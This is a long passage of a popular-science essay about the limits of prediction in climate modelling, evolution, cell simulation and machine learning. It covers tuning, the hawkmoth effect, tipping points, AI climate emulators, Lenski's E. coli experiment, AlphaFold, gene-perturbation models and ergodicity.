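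An error that ruins next month's weather forecast need not ruin a climate projection for the next century, because chaos mostly moves energy around within the atmosphere and ocean. The planet as a whole can keep warming for decades only if energy enters faster than it leaves.

Researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States tested how much the starting state matters. They ran one climate model 30 times, from 1920 to 2100, with starting air temperatures that differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Within weeks the weather in each run was unrelated to the weather in the others, yet all the runs produced similar global warming. But 50-year trends in winter temperature in parts of North America ranged from strong warming to slight cooling. Chaos therefore adds little uncertainty to projections of the global average temperature in 2100, but a good deal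 to projections of one region's temperature over the next few decades.

### Clouds, formulas and tuning

Most climate models use boxes roughly 100 kilometres wide, so they rely on parameterisations for clouds and turbulence even more than weather models do. Modellers also tune these formulas, adjusting uncertain numbers until the model's energy budget and average climate look realistic. Critics object that a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the past for the wrong reasons, and the objection is sometimes justified. Developers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg openly adjusted the clouds in one model to lower its sensitivity to about 3 °C so that it would match the warming since the nineteenth century, which means the match is not independent evidence for the model.

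Tuning could remove less of the warming than this suggests. For a sensitivity of only 1 °C, λ would have to be 3.7. If the other processes were unchanged, clouds would have to increase the outflow by about 2.1 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The IPCC estimated that they instead reduce it by about 0.4, with a range from an increase of 0.1 to a reduction of 0.9. Clouds affect whether the warming is serious or very serious, but nobody has found evidence that they could cancel most of it.

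Some modellers are still dissatisfied. Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute sees a "Kuhnian crisis" in climate research, meaning a crisis of its basic approach, and thinks only much finer grids can resolve it. The journalist Bojanowski reports this view in *Die gegenwärtige Klasse von Klimamodellen gerät in zu viele Widersprüche* and adds that few institutions can afford the computing.

### The hawkmoth effect

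A subtler objection concerns the models' equations. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) accept that forecasters can handle uncertainty about the starting state by giving probabilities, but argue that a slight structural error in a model can make those probabilities badly wrong. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson coined as a counterpart to the butterfly effect.

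Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A novice models each week's change as

r_next = 4r(1 − r),

while the true rule is

r_next = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 populations from nearly the same value and followed them under both rules. After four weeks the two sets of results still overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the novice gave high probabilities to things that did not happen. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear model with even the slightest structural error cannot provide reliable probabilities for guiding decisions.

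Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy, and that climate projections differ from the toy examples in ways that matter. The pond example shows one difference. The novice's model fails at prediction of the first kind, from a known starting state. But over many years its fish population averages exactly half the pond's capacity, and a first-order calculation puts the true average at about 0.4975 of capacity. So a model that can't predict the population in week eight can still give the long-run average almost exactly.

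Small errors in the equations can also change the long-run statistics. If the 4 in the novice's rule is replaced with 3.83, the fish population settles into a repeating cycle of three values, and its statistics look completely different. Whether such errors matter depends on the system and on the question.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reach much the same conclusion in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, arguing that no theorem shows the hawkmoth effect to be typical of nonlinear models. Mathematicians have a natural way to define "almost all" nearby starting states, but no equally natural way to do so for nearby equations. In practice, modellers find that most small changes to a model leave its climate much the same. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* concedes exceptions, including the forecasts for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the European model predicted the landfall near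 New York very accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea.

The two sides still disagree. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and that structural error limits such forecasts in principle. Their warning applies best to very detailed projections. The British government's 2009 projections, for example, gave probabilities for squares 25 kilometres wide up to the end of the century. The energy balance does not support anything like that precision. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, advise decision-makers to use the best estimate of the real quantity, which may differ from the number an imperfect model produces.

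### Climates that nobody has observed

Instruments have never recorded Earth's climate with 560 parts per million of CO₂ in the atmosphere. The climate scientist David Stainforth, in an essay reposted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, concludes that past observations alone cannot yield reliable predictions, because they don't contain the necessary information. Physics-based models can calculate conditions outside the record, which a statistical trend cannot do reliably, because air, water and radiation will obey the same laws in 2100.

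Researchers can test such calculations on other changes in outside conditions. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict a global cooling of about half a degree, and the planet cooled by roughly that much. Brian Soden and colleagues later reproduced the cooling in a model only when they included the water vapour feedback. Ancient climates provide larger tests. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was roughly 6 °C colder than before industrialisation. When researchers simulated that period with an American model, CESM2, it produced a cooling of about 11 °C. The model's clouds were evidently too sensitive, a fault that researchers had not detected by comparing it with today's weather.

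Such tests help only with processes that the models include. In 1974 chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would gradually thin the ozone layer. They were right about the direction, but nobody predicted the most dramatic effect, the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. According to Nabergall and colleagues, the models lacked the chemistry that occurs on the surfaces of polar clouds, and no adjustment of the starting state could have made up for that. Beucler and colleagues accept that nobody can verify a physics-based model against a climate that has never occurred.

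### Tipping points

The formula T = F/λ treats λ as constant. If warming strengthens the amplifying feedbacks, λ shrinks. If λ reaches zero, the system moves to a different state instead of settling near its old one, and reversing the original change may not bring it back. Climate scientists call this threshold a tipping point.

The idea also applies to parts of the climate. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water northwards, where it cools and sinks. Melting ice and extra rain dilute the salt, which makes the water less likely to sink. The weaker circulation brings less salt, which can weaken it further. Nabergall and colleagues note that some models predict a massive collapse under warming, while others with similar formulas for ocean mixing do not.

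A system near a tipping point should recover slowly from small disturbances. If a disturbance fades as e^(−at), the typical recovery time is 1/a, which grows without limit as a falls towards zero. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for this slowing in Atlantic temperature records, and in 2023 they estimated that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Other researchers varied the assumptions and the data and obtained dates from the middle of this century to thousands of years ahead. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

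Tipping points add less uncertainty to projections of global temperature than to projections for particular places. A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would mainly redistribute heat, cooling north-western Europe and shifting tropical rain, while the extra greenhouse gases would go on trapping heat. The large ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt. But for a planner who needs to know about winters in Norway in 2090, a tipping point could change the projection substantially.

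### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. In ten of them, the projected warming was consistent with the warming observed after publication. The paper then compared warming per unit of forcing, to allow for differences between the forcing each modeller had assumed and the best estimate of the actual forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

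The best-known inaccurate projection is the middle scenario that Hansen's group published in 1988, which projected warming about 50 per cent too fast. Much of the error came from overestimating the growth of methane and chlorofluorocarbons. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, and later tightened the agreement. The model was also somewhat too sensitive to greenhouse gases, but this mattered less than the wrong assumptions about what people would emit.

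The record of these projections is impressive because the earliest ones did not continue an existing trend, since the planet had warmed very little, if at all, between the 1940s and 1970. But the record covers only one quantity, the global average temperature, over at most about half a century. The estimates of actual forcing are also uncertain, mainly because nobody measured the cooling effect of air pollution well.

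### Hot models and climate sensitivity

Newer models are not always better at projecting warming. For the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), modelling centres around the world ran the same experiments. Mark Zelinka and colleagues found in 2020 that climate sensitivity in 27 of the models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with ten above 4.5 °C. The main reason for the high values was that clouds outside the tropics thinned or reflected less sunlight as the simulated climate warmed. Several of the most sensitive models also overestimated the warming of recent decades.

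The IPCC did not simply average them. It combined the models with observed warming, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual feedbacks, which is close to what Thompson and Smith recommend. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Since then, studies have pulled in both directions:

- In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues re-examined the ice-age evidence, allowing for the way ice sheets concentrate cooling at high latitudes. Their combined estimate was 2.9 °C, with a likely range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C.
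- In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance since 2001. Models with sensitivities below about 2.5 °C did not reproduce the observed trend.
- Hansen's group argues for about 4.5 °C, on the view that falling air pollution is now exposing warming that it had hidden. Most other estimates are lower.

The exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024 intensified this dispute. The World Meteorological Organization put the two years at about 1.45 and 1.55 °C above the late nineteenth century. In March 2024 Gavin Schmidt of NASA wrote that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than expected and that the known causes did not explain the gap. El Niño contributed to the warmth, as did a 2020 rule that cut sulphur in ships' fuel, though the size of the rule's effect is disputed.

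Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues searched long model runs, in which nothing outside the climate system changed, for a jump in global temperature as large as the one from 2022 to 2023. They found one in only 1.6 per cent of cases, but in about 10 per cent when an El Niño followed a long spell of its cold counterpart, La Niña, as happened in 2023. Helge Goessling and colleagues linked the extra warmth in 2023 to a loss of low cloud, which let the planet absorb more sunlight. If chance or cleaner air caused that loss, estimates of climate sensitivity would change little. If warming caused it, the higher estimates become more plausible. Two years are too few to decide between these explanations, but all sides expect warming to continue and disagree only about how fast.

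### Rainfall and winds

Regional projections are much less reliable than global ones. In many places, some models project more rainfall and others project less. Energy conservation limits how far the global average temperature can vary, but no comparably simple rule determines where winds carry moisture.

Nearly all models share some errors, which averaging their results does not remove. From about 1980 the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific cooled slightly, while most models simulated warming. Surface temperatures there influence rainfall across the Americas and low cloud over the ocean. Similarly, Robert Vautard and colleagues (2023) found that heat extremes in western Europe had increased faster than models simulate, partly because southerly winds had become more frequent. None of the 170 simulations they examined had a wind-driven trend as large as the observed one. Chance may account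 for part of the difference, but the lack of a match in so many simulations suggests that the models also get the circulation wrong.

### What AI climate models do in a warmer world

Predicting unobserved climates is hardest for AI models trained on past weather. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic comparison of such models as climate simulators. Six groups submitted eight models trained on the ERA5 reconstruction of the weather for 1979–2014, though one used slightly different years. The models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given only the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight.

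The organisers deliberately withheld CO₂ because its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it as a clock and learn when particular events, such as big El Niños, occurred. Physics-based models can do without it in this experiment. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) explains that the land in these models warms when the sea warms, even if CO₂ stays at its pre-industrial level, because warmer, moister air blows in from the ocean and sends more infrared radiation down to the surface.

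The AI models did well on the historical period. Most came closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model used for comparison, but unlike GFDL-CM4, they had been trained on ERA5. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño. However, several underestimated the warming trend, some even in the years they had been trained on.

Henn and colleagues then warmed the whole sea surface by 2 °C and by 4 °C. Physics-based models respond with a similar warming of the air over the sea and a larger one over land. The AI models disagreed widely:

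| AI models | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Close to the physics-based model, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

It is physically implausible that warming the sea would cool the land. NeuralGCM-HRD uses physical equations for the large-scale flow, which may have helped it, but DLESyM is made of neural networks and did about as well. Henn and colleagues considered whether the problem came from the placeholder values that some networks receive for sea temperature over land. Those values do not fully explain the results, because models that handled the land in the same way behaved differently.

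Better training data can fix much of this. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes an AI model that imitates a physics-based one called SHiELD. The version trained only on simulations of the historical period also cooled the land when the sea warmed by 4 °C. A newer version, trained on more than those simulations, matched SHiELD's temperature response with a typical error of 0.22 °C. This shows only that it copies SHiELD well, including any errors SHiELD makes with clouds. Beucler and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases, pollution and land use changed together in the one history on record, so a network cannot easily learn from it what each would do alone. They also note that smaller errors in short forecasts do not guarantee more accurate climate projections, so the coarse-graining that helps networks forecast next week's weather may not help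 them project the next century's climate.

### Landgrebe and Smith on the next hundred years

In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can reliably predict the climate for the next 100 years, program cells or emulate the human mind. They argue that predictive models need regular behaviour, which most systems lack.

Individual storms follow no repeating pattern, but global temperature is regular enough to project because the planet's energy budget has to balance, and λ summarises how it does so. Landgrebe and Smith allow in their 2026 paper that mathematics can model complex systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes. In 2023 they described a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather. A projection of global temperature is partial in the same sense. It leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere and gives a range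 that depends on emissions.

Whether Landgrebe and Smith are right therefore depends on what "reliable" means. If it means a complete description of the climate, or the exact temperature in 2100, they are right, but climate scientists don't claim to provide either. If it means a range narrow enough to guide decisions about emissions, the first 50 years of results are evidence against them. Projections for the second 50 years rest on physics and ancient climates, since nobody has yet been able to check a projection over a full century. Landgrebe and Smith's scepticism is much better founded for rainfall in a single river basin, or for the date at which an ocean current might collapse.

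Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper also argues that low error on past data does not guarantee that a learning system will stay accurate once conditions change. The AI models that simulated cooling over land are an example. The objection applies less to physics-based models, because their basic laws do not come from weather records. To extend it to global warming as a whole, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify a process that could offset several watts per square metre for decades and that has not shown up in evidence from the ice ages or in satellite data.

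## What makes organisms and evolution hard to predict?

Organisms obey the same physical laws as the atmosphere, but biologists can rarely predict them from those laws. Climate modellers can start from an energy budget that has to balance, while biologists have no equation as widely applicable for predicting what a cell will do when they switch off one of its genes.

Organisms are hard to predict partly because they have so many different kinds of parts. A weather model needs only a few quantities to describe the air in each box. The gut bacterium Escherichia coli has more than 4,000 genes, and most of them specify different proteins, each with its own partners and reaction rates. A part can also have more than one function, as Poli noted. In ducks, a protein in the lens of the eye is also an enzyme that processes lactate in other tissues.

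Organisms also regulate themselves, which makes some things about them easy to predict. A healthy person's temperature a year from now will be about 37 °C, and no one can forecast the outdoor temperature that accurately so far ahead. But regulation can also undo an intervention. Many melanomas and some bowel cancers have the same mutation in a gene called BRAF, which keeps their cells dividing. A drug that blocks the mutant protein shrank tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation, but in only about one in twenty bowel cancer patients with it. In 2012 researchers found that the mutant protein's activity suppresses a second growth signal in bowel cancer cells, so blocking the protein lets that signal restart division. Doctors now treat these bowel cancers with drugs that block both the protein and the second signal.

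An organism's evolutionary history also makes its behavior hard to predict. Two bacteria in identical flasks may respond differently to the same change because their ancestors acquired different mutations thousands of generations ago.

### Can anyone list what evolution might produce?

These difficulties make it hard to calculate what organisms will do. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the stronger claim that nobody can state evolution's phase space, the set of all its possible states, in advance, because evolution keeps creating new relevant variables. Physicists, by contrast, fix the phase space of a billiard table before they calculate where a ball will go.

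Longo and colleagues start from the premise that anyone writing equations of motion must first know which variables matter. In evolution these are traits and functions, such as hearing or flight, and selection determines which of them matter by acting on whole organisms. Any part of an organism has many effects, and any of those could become useful in some surroundings. Longo and colleagues hold that the possible uses have no definite number and no natural order, so no procedure can list them. The surroundings also change, partly because organisms alter them. They conclude that nobody can write the equations or supply the boundary conditions needed to solve them, so no law "entails" evolution in the sense of letting someone deduce its course. Kauffman repeated the claim in *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), concluding that nobody could deduce how life evolves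 using mathematics based on set theory.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets many fish hover without effort. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. In their account, water got into some lungs, and the mixture of air and water happened to affect how well the fish floated. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them, so the new organ also created a new habitat. They argue that no one could name every change of use like the lung's that might occur in humans over the next three million years.

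The swim bladder supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Archimedes worked out the condition for floating in the third century BC. If a fish's flesh and bones are 5 per cent denser than sea water, gas has to fill about 5 per cent of its volume, and a biologist could have calculated this before any swim bladder existed. The fish's density was always available as a variable. But the biologist could not have known that, of all a lung's effects, its effect on buoyancy would be the one that mattered.

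*The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* draws a related distinction between spaces that exist before evolution moves through them, particularly those of DNA and protein sequences, and spaces that evolution constructs. A protein 200 amino acids long, with 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from at each position, has 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible sequences. We can define that set easily, although the universe will never produce more than a tiny fraction of it. Knowing what the sequences would do is much harder. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* reports that researchers who tried to derive every possible trait from every possible sequence have considered only extremely simple traits, such as the activity of one enzyme.

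*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) tested the claim mathematically. It treats each large-scale description of a system as a coarse-graining, which sorts the detailed states into groups. Three states can be grouped in 5 ways and ten states in 115,975, but the number of groupings is finite for any finite number of states. A finite deterministic system also repeats itself eventually, so an exhaustive search would find every variable that will ever matter. The strict claim therefore fails for such systems, though Palessandro adds that the search may be far beyond any real computer.

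In an infinite system, however, it can be impossible to work out which variables will become relevant, even with a fixed phase space and a complete list of candidates. Palessandro imagines an endless row of binary digits and an observer who wants to predict only the first. A mechanism runs every possible computer program a little at a time. It copies digit n into first place only when the nth program, given the number n, stops, and digit n then matters to the prediction. Predicting whether digit n will ever matter therefore means solving the halting problem, which no program can do for every n. The example shows that Longo and colleagues' idea is coherent, but it is contrived and infinite, and nobody has shown that evolution resembles it.

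Evolution also repeats itself. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, and that the marsupial Tasmanian wolf resembled a true wolf. They argue that without a fixed space of possibilities, nobody can give the probability of such a coincidence. That may be so, but people can expect hunting animals in clear water to evolve good eyes without an exact probability. The argument rules out deducing the whole course of evolution, but not finding regularities in quantities that people can define beforehand.

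### Lenski's twelve populations

Fitness in a constant environment is such a quantity. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of E. coli from the same strain, in flasks containing a little glucose. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold again, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, which it can later revive.

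To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria (E) with a reference strain (R) and let them compete. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates,

w = ln(E_end/E_start) / ln(R_end/R_start),

after allowing for the daily dilution. If the evolved bacteria multiply 200-fold while the reference strain multiplies 100-fold, w is 1.15.

Lenski's group fitted two curves to the average fitness over the first 50,000 generations, with t as the number of generations:

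hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

Both rise more and more slowly. The hyperbola never exceeds 1.70, while the power law passes that value after about 52,000 generations and has no upper limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations to see which curve predicted better:

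| Generations | Observed gain in fitness | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The second row is the fairest test, because the curves had not been fitted to that period. The power law's prediction was somewhat too low, but much closer than the hyperbola's. The power law works even though nobody predicted the individual mutations. The group explains that a helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already fit, and that lineages with different helpful mutations compete. Many unpredictable events then add up to a smooth average, as they do for Weaver's insurer.

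The average is more dependable than the differences between populations. Typical pairs of populations differed in fitness by several per cent, and the three fittest of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) used data from the experiment's earlier competitions to recalculate fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point, and a different population was the fittest overall.

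After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to live on citrate, a change that nothing in the curve suggested. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, but E. coli normally cannot consume it when oxygen is present. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier ones. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by using the frozen samples to rerun evolution from different points in that population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples did sometimes evolve the ability again, so at least one mutation that made this more likely had occurred by about generation 20,000.

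The group later traced the decisive step to a duplicated stretch of DNA. E. coli already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication placed a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present, giving an old part a new use, as happened with the swim bladder.

Biologists could have named this possibility beforehand, since they had put the citrate in the flasks themselves, but they could not have said which population would come to use it, or when. The effect on the measurements fits Longo and colleagues' argument better. Among the citrate users, the result of a competition came to depend strongly on how crowded and how common each type was. The standard fitness test no longer suited them, so Lenski and colleagues left that population out of their analysis, along with two others whose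 colonies had become hard to count. The smooth curve therefore describes only populations for which fitness, its one variable, is still a meaningful measure.

Experiments with proteins show a similar mix of regularity and chance. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, researchers repeatedly evolved proteins to bind particular partners. When they selected for a binding pattern that had evolved in nature, every lineage acquired it, but the sequences that produced it varied. When they selected for a pattern that had never evolved in nature, lineages from some starting proteins acquired it easily, while those from others died out.

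### Predicting influenza

Influenza forecasters face a changing environment and a deadline. Each February the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends strains for the northern winter's vaccine, because manufacturers need about six months to make it. If a strain has a share x of infections and an advantage f over the rest, its share a year later should be

x_next = xe^f / (xe^f + 1 − x).

If x is 20 per cent and f is 1, the share doubles to about 40 per cent. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig built a forecasting model on this principle. They estimated f from mutations that help the virus escape people's immunity and from others that probably harm the virus.

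In the same year Richard Neher and colleagues estimated fitness from the shape of the virus's family tree, reasoning that successful strains branch quickly. In tests on past data, their method gave useful information about the next season's ancestor in 16 of 19 years, but it came close to the best possible choice in only about 30 per cent of cases. Pierre Barrat-Charlaix, Neher and colleagues found in 2021 that the method had probably succeeded for a different reason. It tended to choose strains close to the average sequence, which resemble future strains more than a typical strain does. It had little power to predict which mutations would spread. The best guide to that was how common a mutation already was, as it would be if mutations spread by chance alone.

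Forecasts also fail when a new strain spreads after the vaccine strains are chosen. In the winter of 2014–15 the main virus had changed so much that the American vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about 19 per cent. In 2025 another branch, called subclade K, spread after the WHO's choice. The pandemic virus of 2009 came from pigs and combined genes from several lineages, so tracking human strains could not have revealed it. Machine learning may improve the routine choices. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that their program, VaxSeer, would have chosen a better match than the WHO in nine of ten past seasons for one type of flu. VaxSeer does not yet have a comparable record of forecasts made in advance.

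### Simulating a whole cell

Longo and colleagues do not apply their thesis to organisms that already exist, and they accept that physics could explain how a heart works once it has evolved. How far biologists can calculate the behaviour of an existing cell is therefore a separate question.

In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first model of a whole cell, the bacterium Mycoplasma genitalium, which has 525 genes. They divided its life into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modelled each with its own mathematics. For each simulated second, the program runs the processes separately and then combines their effects. According to *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, a run of 128 simulated cells agreed with measurements of doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity. This agreement is a weak test, because Karr's team had fitted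 parts of the model to data of this kind. A harder test is predicting which genes the cell cannot live without, and the model was right for 79 per cent of genes.

Much of the later work concerns JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers simplified by removing nearly every gene it could do without. Its genome has 543,000 base pairs and 493 genes, according to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*. Biologists still do not know what all of these genes do. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when researchers published the cell's predecessor in 2016, they could not assign a specific function to 149 genes, about 31 per cent of the total. A later count in *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* lists 91 of syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. A model cannot include reactions that nobody has identified,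 so these gaps cause structural model error.

Modellers have still made rapid progress. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a model from Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group that tracks syn3A's chemical reactions and generally reproduces experimental results. In 2025 Zane Thornburg and others in the group reported a three-dimensional simulation of the whole cell cycle, about 100 minutes of growth followed by division. It matched the measured doubling time and number of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins. Molecules meet by chance, so every simulated cell is different, and the model predicts the range of outcomes rather than the fate of a particular cell.

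Other researchers want to simulate how the individual molecules move. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a complete molecular model of syn3A. A newer version, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, contains 7,193 proteins but is only about half the real cell's diameter, so it has about an eighth of the volume. It is a detailed starting state, and simulating a full cell cycle from it would take far more computing.

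A model that accurately predicted the behavior of cells with one genome would also become steadily less accurate as the cells evolved. In 2023 Roy Moger-Reischer, Jay Lennon and colleagues reported that removing so many genes had reduced the fitness of a close relative of syn3A by more than half, and that the cells regained the lost fitness within 2,000 generations.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm Caenorhabditis elegans is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them in 1986. Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been trying to simulate the animal since 2011, but nobody has reproduced its full range of behaviour.

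The map shows which neurons touch, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons without direct contact. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the map, partly because of signals outside the mapped connections. A map of a human brain's wiring may likewise not be enough to emulate it.

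Partial simulations do better. In 2024 a Chinese group combined a model of 136 of the worm's neurons with a simulated body, which crawled towards food along a zigzag path much as real worms do. Because the group fitted the connection strengths to recordings, the match shows that such a network can produce the movement, but not whether the worm's own network produces it in the same way.

### Why AlphaFold succeeded

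A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Yet in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a typical error of about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. To predict a new protein's structure, AlphaFold also uses related sequences from other species. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may work badly until another mutation makes its partner smaller. Over millions of years the two positions therefore tend to change together, and the program can use this pattern to infer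 that they touch. AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

Natural selection had in effect tested protein variants and preserved those that worked. The inherited history that makes an organism's future harder to predict thus provided the data that made this prediction possible. That history also limited what the program could do. AlphaFold 2 usually gives one shape even for proteins that switch between two, and its designers did not build it to predict how a single mutation changes a protein's stability.

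### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists hoped to repeat this success with whole cells. They used measurements of gene activity in millions of cells to train foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers later adapt to particular tasks. Some developers claimed that their models could predict the effects of altering a gene.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. In the first test, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The rival was a formula that adds up the two separate effects:

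y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0.

Here y_0 is the activity of every gene in untreated cells, y_A and y_B are the activities after each single change, and y_AB is the predicted activity after both changes, all on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 7 when gene A is more active, and 6 when gene B is more active. The formula predicts an activity of 8 when A and B are both more active.

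Every network made larger errors than this additive formula, partly because genes seldom interact strongly. Of 124,000 combinations, only 5,035, about 4 per cent, differed detectably from the sum. None of the networks identified these exceptions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells, although this was where they had the most room to improve on the formula, which cannot predict exceptions. For genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no network consistently beat the average of the training results.

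Later tests have mostly given the same result. *Systema* found on ten datasets that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the best neural networks. Part of the dispute is about how to score predictions. Altering a gene leaves most other genes nearly unchanged, so an average can score well while missing the few changes that a drug developer cares about. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on other measures, and concludes that the question is still open.

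Landgrebe and Smith complain in their book that 20 years of large biological data projects, in which both took part, produced few results that matter for human health. The gene tests fit that complaint, but AlphaFold is evidence that it doesn't hold across biology. The type of data seems to matter more than the amount. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests on unseen genes, a simple linear model consistently beat all the other approaches when it had first been trained on data from deliberate gene changes in a different cell line. Training on data from millions of undisturbed cells helped very little.

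## When do past data fail as a guide to the future?

Machine learning works when past data resemble future data in the ways that matter. In the gene tests they often did not, so records of undisturbed cells were little help in predicting altered ones. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that such failures should be expected in complex systems generally, because these systems lack a property called ergodicity, without which good results on past data do not guarantee good results on future data.

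A process is ergodic if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories. One person who rolls a fair die a million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who roll it once each. For any quantity f that depends on the state x, ergodicity means that

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_n))/n → E[f] as n grows,

where the left side is the average over time and E[f] is the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that this holds for almost every starting state if the probabilities stay constant and the phase space does not divide into regions that histories never leave. One long record can then stand in for all the histories that nobody observed.

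### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) describes a gamble in which the two averages differ. A player tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting wealth.

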